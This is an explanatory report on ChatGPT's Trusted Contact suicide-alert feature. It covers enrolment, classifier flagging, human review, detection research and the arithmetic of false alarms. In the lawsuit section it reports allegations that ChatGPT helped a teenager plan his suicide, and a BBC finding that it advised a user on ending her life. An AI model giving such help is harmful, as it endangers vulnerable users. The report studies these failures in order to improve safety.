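# How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact alerts are triggered, reviewed and sent

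## What Trusted Contact is and how a user sets it up

Trusted Contact is an optional safety setting in OpenAI's ChatGPT. It lets an adult user name one other adult whom OpenAI may notify if the user's conversations suggest a serious risk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI launched it for personal accounts on 7 May 2026.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), describes the whole sequence. The user invites someone from the settings menu, and the feature becomes active once that person accepts. If OpenAI's automated monitoring later detects a conversation that seems to show a "serious safety concern" (the flag), ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the trusted contact and suggests opening lines for contacting that person directly (the user warning). A small team of trained staff then reads the flagged conversation and decides how serious it is (human review).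 If they also see a possible serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the trusted contact a short message (the alert) that gives the general reason and asks them to check in with the user, but contains no chat text.

The user receives a warning before any person reads the conversation. According to OpenAI's main help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation that produces no warning will not go to human review or lead to an alert. The standard is a serious safety concern, but OpenAI has published no detailed definition of this and describes it inconsistently. The launch post refers to users harming themselves, while the help pages mention only suicide. Neither explains whether the difference is deliberate.

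### The vocabulary of detection

OpenAI calls the software that flags text "automated monitoring systems" and says little more about it on these pages. Trusted Contact very probably uses one or more classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, because they are the usual tool for this work. A classifier normally scores each piece of text and flags it if the score is above a threshold that the operator sets.

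Such a program can raise a false alarm by flagging someone who isn't at serious risk, or it can miss someone who is. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed cases but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both errors at once, the operator needs a better classifier or more information to feed it.

OpenAI has acknowledged missed cases and the possibility of false alarms in related systems. In August 2025, it conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was, and said it was tuning its thresholds. Those failures involved blocking content, not alerting third parties. A month later, OpenAI accepted in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that its new alerts to parents might sometimes go out when there was no real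 danger, but argued that this was better than staying silent.

People measure these errors with precision, recall and specificity. In an invented batch of 1,000 conversations, 10 are from people at serious risk. A classifier flags 20 conversations, and 8 of them are real cases. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80% (medical papers call this sensitivity). Its specificity, the share of cases without the risk that it correctly leaves unflagged, is 978 out of 990, or 98.8%. Someone who hears only the specificity will think the classifier is nearly perfect, even though 12 of its 20 flags are mistakes.

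The same measures can be applied to the whole process, including human review, but the results will differ because reviewers can dismiss a mistaken flag but can't catch a conversation that never reached them. The launch post and the help pages give no figures, with or without human review.

### From the lawsuits to the launch

OpenAI developed Trusted Contact while bereaved families were suing the company. In late August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* reported the following week. The complaint alleges that the boy had discussed four earlier attempts with ChatGPT and that the chatbot later helped him plan his death, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces a trusted contact feature for users at risk of self-harm*. The suit, Raine v. OpenAI, also alleges that moderation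 software was scoring his messages for self-harm throughout. Other families have sued since. OpenAI has denied the allegations in the first case, according to projuktizonebd's blog post on the launch, *ChatGPT users can now choose a trusted contact* (2026).

The death of Sophie Rottenberg, which never reached court, shows more clearly what a feature like this might be for. Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts that she confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, in exchanges running to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, but it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Her parents and best friend did not know how bad things were, and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. No one in her life could see the chats,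 the fullest record of her state of mind, until after she had died.

On 26 August 2025, the same week as the Raine suit, OpenAI wrote in a post that it was considering letting people opt in to having ChatGPT reach out to a designated contact "in severe cases". The post also mentioned a milder option, in which users would message or call saved contacts themselves with one click and suggested wording. The finished product has elements of both, since the warning to the user includes conversation starters before any alert is sent.

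The August post also said that a small team reviewed conversations in which users were planning to harm other people. The team could ban accounts and refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to law enforcement. OpenAI was not then referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing the private nature of ChatGPT conversations. Alerting a contact the user has chosen is a compromise between calling the police and telling nobody.

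In early September 2025, OpenAI previewed a 120-day plan that included letting people add trusted contacts, with a "focused effort" to ship as much as possible before the end of the year, Axios reported. OpenAI first introduced alerts for teenagers, as part of the parental controls it released on 29 September, which let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case. If the team finds acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert unless they have opted out. Trusted Contact also uses software detection and then staff review before a message goes to someone outside the chat. But linked parents receive alerts by default, while an adult user has to find the setting, decide to use it and persuade someone to accept.

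The adult version missed the 120-day window by more than four months. Pressure on OpenAI grew before its release. According to Tech Edition, a BBC investigation in November 2025 reported at least one case in which ChatGPT had advised a user on ending her life. OpenAI responded that it had strengthened its handling of such conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that Trusted Contact would roll out "over the coming weeks", so not every eligible user had it on the first day.

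No law seems to have required OpenAI to add the alert. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol for conversations about suicide and to refer users to crisis services. New York's companion chatbot law, in effect since November 2025, has similar requirements. Showing a helpline message to the user can meet much of what both laws require. As enacted, neither law requires an operator to notify a friend or relative, and OpenAI mentions no legal duty in its launch post. OpenAI could therefore probably change or withdraw the alert without breaking either law.

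### Enrolment, step by step

According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, the user opens Settings, selects "Trusted contact" and then "Add contact", enters the person's name and email address, ticks a consent box and saves. A phone number is optional, though OpenAI recommends adding one. Each account can have one trusted contact.

ChatGPT then sends the invitation by email, SMS, WhatsApp or in the app, depending on the details the user supplied and whether the other person has an account. The invitation explains the role and includes the user's name and email address. The invited person doesn't need a ChatGPT account, according to OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact*, and has one week to accept. If they decline, let the week run out or turn out to be ineligible, OpenAI tells the user, who can choose someone else. The feature is off until somebody accepts.

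OpenAI urges users to talk to their chosen contact beforehand and suggests what to say, for example that a message from ChatGPT would mean the user could do with a check-in. In its help pages, it also advises choosing someone who is usually reachable and likely to respond with care. It asks the contact only to get in touch, listen, and help the user find further support, and it tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe.

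A user can name only one contact, so there is no backup if that person is asleep or on a plane. OpenAI acknowledges that a contact may not always be available and warns users not to rely on the feature alone. It says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service or a substitute for mental health care.

A user can't edit a trusted contact's phone number or email address. They have to remove the contact and add them again with the new details, and the contact then has another week to accept. The instructions don't mention any cover in the meantime, so the user presumably has no trusted contact until that person accepts.

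Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI says that when the user removes a contact, ChatGPT sends that person a brief notice. This keeps the contact from assuming they will still be alerted, but it could also make removal awkward, for instance after a breakup or if the user has come to fear the contact's reaction.

Users and their trusted contacts must be at least 18, except that contacts in South Korea must be at least 19. It is not quite clear whether an 18-year-old user in South Korea qualifies, because OpenAI's help page marks the age requirement for users with the same asterisk, but the footnote mentions only contacts. Younger users have parental controls instead.

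Trusted Contact is available for personal accounts in most countries and territories. It is not available in ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, the shared workspaces that OpenAI sells to companies and universities. OpenAI gives no reason, but it may be because an employer or university administers the workspace. If a student enrolls on a personal account and then writes about suicidal thoughts in the university's workspace, the feature does not cover that conversation.

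To enrol, the user gives OpenAI the contact's name, email address and perhaps phone number before the contact has seen or accepted the invitation. OpenAI says it uses these details only to run and secure the feature, and keeps them only as long as it needs to, with exceptions for legal, security and abuse-prevention reasons. A contact who objects can decline the invitation or leave later.

### Who hears about it and who signs up

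Users can set up Trusted Contact only if they know it exists. In September 2026 the American public broadcaster NPR tried to find out how they would learn of it. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never received a notice about Trusted Contact, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. Megan Lim, a producer who had never used the chatbot, then set up a new account on her phone for NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The app asked her to pick a voice but did not mention Trusted Contact.

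Lim asked ChatGPT directly whether it had such a feature for people with mental health issues. ChatGPT first replied that it saw no such general feature and that she might be thinking of another app. It confirmed the feature only after Chatterjee insisted that it was OpenAI's own, and correctly added that users have to turn it on in the settings beforehand. This was one conversation on a new account, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT gets the answer wrong. But OpenAI invites users on its help page to ask ChatGPT about their trusted contact status and how to manage it, and a person in distress is less likely than a reporter to argue with the first answer.

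OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that Trusted Contact did not work in ChatGPT's voice mode and that the company was working on it. This is a large gap, because by September 2026 Plus subscribers could talk to ChatGPT for up to three hours a day, and subscribers to the $200 Pro plan could talk without limit. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* reported in July 2026 that the system would notify a parent if a teenager steered a spoken conversation towards self-harm, so detecting risk in speech does not seem to be the obstacle. OpenAI has not explained why the feature for adults does not yet cover voice.

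There is no sign that this has changed since. OpenAI's release notes, which run to 30 October 2026, list several later updates to voice, including support for plugins on 23 September and a new voice model on 15 October, but they do not mention Trusted Contact again after the launch entry in May. OpenAI could have made a fix or added a prompt for people opening an account without announcing it there.

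Raila said OpenAI had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million users discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT every week. The useful figure would be the share of those users who have an active trusted contact. If that share is low, the feature would cover few of the people at risk, even if flagging and review worked perfectly.

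Raila did describe one way users may hear of the feature. If ChatGPT detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress while a person is typing, it "may" suggest setting up a trusted contact. That suggestion would come late, because the user would still have to choose someone, fill in the form and wait for an acceptance that could take days. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before they are in an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention non-profit Now Matters Now, tried the setup and found the steps simple, but thought she might have struggled with them if she had been very upset.

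Whiteside also provides the closest thing to evidence from the people the feature is for. Earlier in 2026, she and her colleagues held focus groups with members of their peer support groups, people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived an attempt, and asked how chatbots could serve them better. The participants wanted to be able to name a trusted person in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But by Whiteside's account, they wanted someone they could contact themselves when the thoughts became overwhelming. That is closer to the one-click message OpenAI suggested in 2025 than to an alert sent after strangers have read a chat. The participants had also already joined a support group, and Whiteside expects the feature to be especially helpful to those who know from experience what human contact can do in a crisis.

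The endorsements in OpenAI's launch post have a similar basis. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, said that social connection protects people in distress and that identifying a trusted person in advance can make it easier to reach out. Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech, called the feature a step towards "human empowerment". Neither is disinterested, since OpenAI says it worked closely with Evans's association, and De Choudhury sits on the company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. That is no reason to dismiss them, but Evans defends the value of having someone to turn to, which hardly anyone disputes, and neither of them cites a trial of the feature or addresses who will switch it on.

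Jennifer Lockman, who runs the suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that everyone who needs Trusted Contact will set it up. She told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may not respond to a chatbot's nudge, because people who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. Entering a friend's email address means asking that friend to take on a responsibility. A trained clinician can work through that reluctance with a patient and help decide whom to name, but Lockman does not think a bot can do the same. Sophie Rottenberg, who had close friends and family but hid the depth of her despair from all of them, fits Lockman's description. Lockman still sees the feature as another chance to connect people with human support.

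## How automated systems flag a conversation

After a user enrolls, Trusted Contact does nothing more until software flags a conversation, and OpenAI has published about one sentence on what triggers a flag. In its launch post, OpenAI writes that its monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that points to a "serious safety concern". On the main help page, it writes "suicide" instead of "self-harm". OpenAI has not disclosed which model does the monitoring, which signals it responds to, its threshold or its error rate. It also has not said whether the software scores single messages, whole conversations or a user's history across chats.

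OpenAI has an obvious reason not to publish a list of signals, since it would show users what not to write if they wanted to avoid an alert. That doesn't explain why OpenAI hasn't published an error rate, which wouldn't help anyone evade detection. Readers have to infer how the flag probably works from OpenAI's accounts of related systems and from research on other detectors.

### "Self-harm" and "suicide"

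Some people injure themselves to relieve emotional pain and have no wish to die, which clinicians call non-suicidal self-injury. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how language models handle mental health crises, uses "self-harm" only for this kind of injury and puts suicidal thoughts in a separate category. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) puts suicide and deliberate self-injury under a single label. OpenAI's guidelines for ChatGPT from July 2022 to May 2024 counted both suicide and eating disorders as self-harm. The Raine family's lawyers, Edelson PC, reproduce those guidelines in their *First Amended Complaint*.

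Taken literally, the launch post covers a user who describes injuring themselves without any thought of dying, but the help page does not. The help page's wording also excludes eating disorders, which the launch post's may or may not include. The difference may be only loose drafting, and a program that scores text might not separate these groups cleanly anyway. But someone considering enrolling because they injure themselves can't tell from OpenAI's pages whether the feature covers them.

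### Answering, blocking and monitoring

Several of OpenAI's systems respond to signs of distress, and a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

The most visible automated system is the chat model, which writes ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 to refuse to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. The models should also direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. If this works, the user gets a better reply, but nobody else is notified.

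Some automated safeguards work entirely within the chat. Separate classifiers check the chat model's output and block replies that go against its safety training, with stronger protection for minors and people who haven't logged in. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, and that a router passes the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to a different model. OpenAI first used its reasoning models for this, then switched to GPT-5 Instant in some cases to provide help faster.

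The monitoring behind Trusted Contact has a different job. It produces a flag, which can put the conversation in front of staff.

A model can recognise a crisis without responding to it adequately. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 English conversations in which clinicians had written the user's side. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified for connecting the person with help.

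*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found 80 conversations in which the separate safety classifier for Ash, a mental health support chatbot, had missed suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The chat model gave crisis resources in 77 of them anyway. That was a good outcome for Ash, which is meant to get those resources to the user. If the same thing happened with Trusted Contact, the user would see a helpline number, but the trusted contact would not be alerted.

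Public statements about the feature blur the distinction between the chat model and the automated monitoring. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR in August 2026 that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise indirect warning signs, including some that emerge over time. NPR also reported that the chatbot will alert the trusted contact if it detects a serious risk. But OpenAI said at launch that an alert depends on automated monitoring and then on human review. The company has not said whether the chat model's own reading of a conversation plays any part in either step.

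OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards on 91% of a set of difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, up from 77%. These scores measure the quality of the model's replies, not how reliably such conversations are detected. OpenAI wrote in the same post that detecting them "remains an ongoing area of research".

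### From text to score to flag

A classifier needs a written definition of what counts as a case. OpenAI uses guides it calls "taxonomies", which describe the features of sensitive conversations, along with good and bad replies. Outside experts review the definitions. OpenAI did not publish the taxonomies with the October 2025 post, but researchers' labelling rules show the kind of choices involved.

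*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts only explicit statements of present or future intent to physically harm oneself. It excludes past intentions, figures of speech and song lyrics. These rules prevent many false alarms, but by design they also leave out people who only hint. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) adds time labels to 600 clinician-annotated test examples, so a model has to consider when a crisis happened as well as what kind it was.

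OpenAI seems to make similar distinctions. For its October 2025 estimates, it counted users whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It hasn't said which of these standards is closer to a serious safety concern.

The developers then need a program to apply the rules. One way is to have people label thousands of texts and train a model to match their labels. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* describes a classifier of this kind with 125 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Another way is to give a large general-purpose model the written rules and have it apply them. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* took this approach with 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations,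 scoring each from 0 to 2 on the severity of distress and on three other features. Two people independently labelled a sample of 370 conversations and disagreed on 22 of them, so even a perfect classifier would sometimes disagree with a careful human reader.

A typical classifier splits a message into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. A neural network then combines the lists, so the same word can count differently in a film review and in a plea for help. The network gives the message a score between 0 and 1 for each category, such as self-harm or violence. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag a message that scores 0.62 for self-harm but not one that scores 0.48, even if the two differ only in phrasing.

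A score of 0.9 means, roughly, that the text closely resembles text that people labelled as self-harm, not that the writer has a 90% chance of attempting suicide. Unless the labels graded severity, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the case is serious either. A calm account of an attempt ten years ago might score higher than a vague remark from someone in danger tonight.

Many systems add a second check. OpenAI described one when it introduced gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of safety models for other developers. In areas such as self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out the relevant content, and a model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it against a detailed taxonomy. OpenAI presents this as a way to decide how its models should respond, and the description doesn't mention alerts to a third person. Ash's safety classifier also has two stages, a first pass that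 favours recall and a slower language model that favours precision. Trusted Contact may well work similarly, since running a large model over every message would be expensive and staff can read only so much, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### The scores in the Raine complaint

In August 2025, OpenAI's remedy for classifiers that underestimated severity was to tune their thresholds. This helps if dangerous content scores slightly too low. It does little for content that scores near zero, because a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag almost everything else. The complaint in Raine v. OpenAI contains alleged examples of both problems.

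According to Edelson PC, the law firm representing Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content between September 2024 and his death in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the same total when the parents first sued. The lawyers allege that 181 of those messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, and that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

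If these figures are right, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the system's threshold must have been 50% or lower. A 90% threshold would have flagged only 23 messages. Still, 23 is a lot for one person, and the weekly count of flagged messages would have shown the trend even if no single message had scored very high.

The last image Raine uploaded, hours before he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. His parents' lawyers argue that the system had months of context by then, and that OpenAI had the technology to look for patterns across entire chat sessions. A classifier that receives only a picture can't use that context, however good it is at recognising what the picture shows.

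These are allegations that one side chose to put before a court, and they concern the system OpenAI used before it introduced parental alerts or Trusted Contact. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That response defends the chatbot's replies but does not explain what the scores were for. If the complaint is accurate, the software flagged much of what Raine typed, but there was no procedure for telling someone who could help him.

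### Context within and across chats

A classifier that scores each message separately will tend to misjudge messages whose meaning depends on the rest of the conversation. A request for help with a letter to the user's parents is usually harmless, but the letter could be a suicide note if the user has spent the previous hour talking about wanting to die. A bleak passage is less alarming if the conversation shows that it comes from a novel the user is writing.

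Sona, another mental health chatbot, deals with this by waiting until a conversation is over. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how a large language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then classifies the complete transcript. The model also receives stored memories about the user and summaries of up to five earlier conversations. These can help it interpret the new transcript, but they can't trigger an alert without supporting evidence in the current conversation. Without this rule, one bad week could set off alerts for months. The drawback of waiting is that a person in danger halfway through a long conversation isn't flagged until it ends. OpenAI shows its user warning in ChatGPT itself, so its monitoring presumably works sooner, though it hasn't said when.

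Long conversations contain more evidence but are harder for models to handle. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. In *DistressBench*, Rein and colleagues found that models met 68.5% of the clinicians' criteria in conversations with several turns, compared with 74.2% in those with only one. Both points concern models' replies, but a language model used as a classifier may well have similar trouble.

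Risk can also build up over separate chats that each look harmless alone. A week after Trusted Contact launched, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries". A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are not meant to serve as ChatGPT's general memory. Mental health experts helped decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context is relevant, and how long the chat model should consider it.

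In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying because a mistake in a summary can carry over into later chats. OpenAI does not explain who or what scored the summaries, or whether the 4.34 reflects many small errors or a few serious ones.

The post also reports improvements, again in ChatGPT's replies. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% in long single conversations. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI measured both on conversations designed to emulate high-risk situations. It doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't work out how often the model still fails. Neither figure measures how many people at risk the monitoring flags.

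OpenAI also does not say that the summaries feed into Trusted Contact's monitoring or that reviewers see them. That would be a natural use for them, and OpenAI sets the same condition, a "serious safety concern", for using a summary and for an alert. This suggests a connection, but OpenAI may use the phrase for several separate systems.

### How well other detectors perform

With no figures for Trusted Contact, the best guide is research on comparable detectors, much of it by companies testing their own products.

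The audit of Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, is valuable because it used 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Most of its authors work for the company. Stamatis and colleagues had a language model check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read the 344 conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had not, and confirmed 80 real cases. The classifier had flagged another 456 of the model's flagged conversations, which the psychologists did not check in the same way. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier would have caught about 85% of the real cases that the model flagged, and the share would be lower if some were not.

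The language model judge did better. Clinicians who couldn't see its verdicts read a random sample of 600 conversations and found six real cases. The judge had flagged all six, plus five others, so its recall was 100% and its precision 54.5%. Because there were only six real cases, the confidence interval for recall extends down to 54%.

The audit also shows how staffing can determine a threshold. In September 2025, the team sent a conversation to the psychologists if the judge had flagged it in at least one of its four runs and the classifier had missed it. That produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so the team required three runs out of four for the December batch. There must also be a limit to how many conversations OpenAI's reviewers can check, and it may affect how sensitive the company can make its monitoring.

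In three of the 80 missed cases, the chat model didn't give the user crisis resources either. All three involved self-injury rather than suicide. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the word "suicide" on OpenAI's help page could exclude these users.

Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's classifier on conversations annotated by four clinical experts. It flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 without, a specificity of 99.4%. But the 309 were all clear negatives. The comparison left out conversations with some warning signs but no confirmed crisis, where a classifier is most likely to raise a debatable alarm. The researchers, who have ties to the product, also looked for missed cases among Sona's own users and found none. However, they searched only the conversations of people who had already triggered an alert or reported suicidal thoughts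 on a questionnaire, so they would have missed any suicidal user who had done neither.

Only one of these studies tested an OpenAI classifier, and its results were less favorable. For *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate 1,800 messages, half of them about crises, and had two clinicians label them. OpenAI's public moderation model, which other developers can use in their own products, flagged 67.5% of the suicide messages and 70.2% of the self-harm messages. It wrongly flagged only one of the 900 harmless messages, and this combination of many misses and few false alarms suggests a high threshold.

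On a second set of 794 messages written by people, the same model caught 88% of the crises but wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless messages. The results of the two tests differ so much that neither is a good guide to how the model would perform in a third setting. Both tests used single messages rather than conversations. Most of the researchers work for Verily, a health technology company whose own filter caught the largest share of crises in both tests. OpenAI has not said whether Trusted Contact uses this moderation model.

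A word list can identify suicide-related language more accurately than a large language model. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* compared a list of words and phrases with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 171,468 real phone entries by 22 teenagers. Both found 86% of the entries that trained raters had marked as suicide-related, but the language model raised many more false alarms. The raters had marked 57% of the entries the word list flagged, compared with about 36% of those the model flagged, a figure calculated from its published scores. Newer models may do better, but short pieces of text give any model little context. Word lists also have an advantage when researchers adapt them to the people they are studying, as they did here.

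In all of these studies, a "real case" is a text that people judged to be one, so a recall of 100% means that the software flagged every text they had labeled that way. It doesn't show that the software can predict who will attempt suicide. Trusted Contact doesn't strictly need that ability, since the alert is only a request for a friend to check in.

### Hints, fiction, jokes and other languages

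The good results come mostly from messages that state the risk directly. In the Verily test, Nelson and colleagues classed 91% of the crisis messages as direct expressions of risk and 9% as ambiguous. Stamatis and her colleagues found in transcripts from Ash that real users often described risk in indirect and very personal ways. In one case, the safety classifier missed messages that made sense only with what the user had explained earlier, but the chat model interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources.

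Automated systems can also wrongly flag fiction. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations between people and Replika, a companion chatbot. Some labelled a harmless role-play scene as physical aggression. Mistral Medium 3 wrongly flagged 417 of 465 safe conversations, or 90%. The benchmark covers many kinds of harm, so this figure can't be applied to suicide detection, but a novelist using ChatGPT to write a dark chapter could be wrongly flagged too.

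Jokes and idioms raise similar problems, and some developers write special rules for them. *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) describes filters for quotations, news about other people, and slang or idioms that contain alarming words. It notes that the slang and idiom filter is especially important in Chinese. These filters need constant updating because slang changes, and Nelson and colleagues ask for test data that reflect current slang.

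Much less evidence exists for languages other than English. Nelson and colleagues tested only English messages, as did Rein and colleagues, and the Sona trial required participants to speak English. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) concludes that language models can feasibly sort transcripts of Arabic calls into two risk categories, but warns against relying on averages. If a model correctly sorts 98% of low-risk calls and 60% of high-risk calls, its average is 79%, even though it misses four in ten high-risk calls. OpenAI offers Trusted Contact in most countries but has published no results for any language, so a user who writes in Arabic or Korean can't know whether the monitoring works as well as it does in English.

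## Why rare events produce false alarms

A classifier that seldom makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the people it flags when real cases are so rare that false alarms outnumber them. The precision of Trusted Contact's flags therefore depends on prevalence, the share of enrolled users who are at serious risk, as well as on recall and specificity.

### How common suicidal conversations are

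The best available estimates date from October 2025, before Trusted Contact existed. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. The first figure is more useful here because it counts people, and each alert is about a person.

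Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the 0.15% to 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. Platformer hoped OpenAI would release updated data within six months to a year, but OpenAI seems not to have published a newer estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February, which would mean about 1.35 million people if the share had stayed the same. OpenAI probably could update the share, because it wrote in the system card (safety document) for GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, that measurements of live use can provide real-time signals of how common such risks are.

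The 0.15% also comes from a detection system that makes mistakes. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on them. If its system wrongly counted one user in a thousand, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for either kind of error.

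In a footnote to the same post, OpenAI accepts that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives". It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI was writing about detecting unsafe conversations in general, roughly six months before it launched Trusted Contact, but the same arithmetic applies to Trusted Contact alerts.

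### One million enrolled users

Suppose one million enrolled users are active in a given week and resemble ChatGPT's users as a whole. At 0.15%, 1,500 of them are real cases. The other rates in this calculation are assumptions. If the software has a recall of 90%, it flags 1,350 of the real cases and misses 150. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. That makes 11,335 flags, of which about 12% are correct.

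The general formula is:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ [prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

If half the people in a test were real cases, the same classifier would have a precision of about 99%. Developers often test on balanced sets like this, and the generated messages that the Verily researchers used are one example. High precision in such a test is therefore weak evidence of high precision in everyday use, where real cases are rare.

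If human reviewers then confirm 90% of the real cases they read and reject 95% of the others, they send about 1,215 correct alerts and 499 mistaken ones, which raises precision to about 71%. The other 285 real cases get no alert, because the software missed 150 and the reviewers dismissed 135. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", but it has not said how often that happens.

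Human review stops nearly 9,500 false alarms from reaching a trusted contact. But by then, ChatGPT has warned the users involved that it may notify someone, and a staff member has read their conversations.

These errors also add up over time. If false flags were spread randomly across enrolled users, a weekly rate of 1% would give about 40% of them at least one unwarranted user warning within a year. The same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, though, such as novelists who write bleak plots. Even so, OpenAI probably couldn't run a feature that gave this many unwarranted warnings, so the feature's real specificity is presumably well above 99%.

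The false alarm rate also depends on whether the software scores whole weeks or single messages. The 99% specificity in this example applies to a person's whole week. If the software scored each message with 99% specificity, a user who sent 100 harmless messages a week would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. To keep the weekly rate at 1%, the software would need a specificity of about 99.99% per message. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, which they wouldn't quite be.

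The assumed recall may be too high. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts without triggering any parental alerts.

### When software and staff make the same mistakes

The 71% figure depends on staff recognising the software's mistakes. Rejecting 95% of false alarms is harder than rejecting 95% of ordinary chats, because the false alarms have already misled a classifier. Some will mislead staff too, especially if staff and software use the same written definitions.

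If staff rejected only half of the false flags, they would send about 4,990 mistaken alerts, and precision would fall to about 20%. If they accepted every flag, precision would return to 12%, the rate without review, and human review would only delay the alerts.

Shared blind spots affect missed cases differently and can reduce their number. Suppose staff would dismiss exactly the cases that the software had already missed. Staff would then confirm all 1,350 real cases they saw. The total missed would be 150, compared with 285 if staff and software made unrelated mistakes, but neither would catch those 150.

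There is no published measure of how well OpenAI's reviewers do. OpenAI reported that the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether a model's reply was desirable. Judging a user's level of danger is a different task, but that level of agreement is a reason not to take 90% and 95% for granted.

### How many reviewers this would take

A rate of 11,335 flags a week is about 67 an hour. If each took ten minutes to review, which is another assumption, the work would occupy 11.2 reviewers at all times, so a team of 11 would slowly fall behind. Covering it with 40-hour weeks would take about 47 full-time staff, before allowing for holidays, training or breaks from distressing material.

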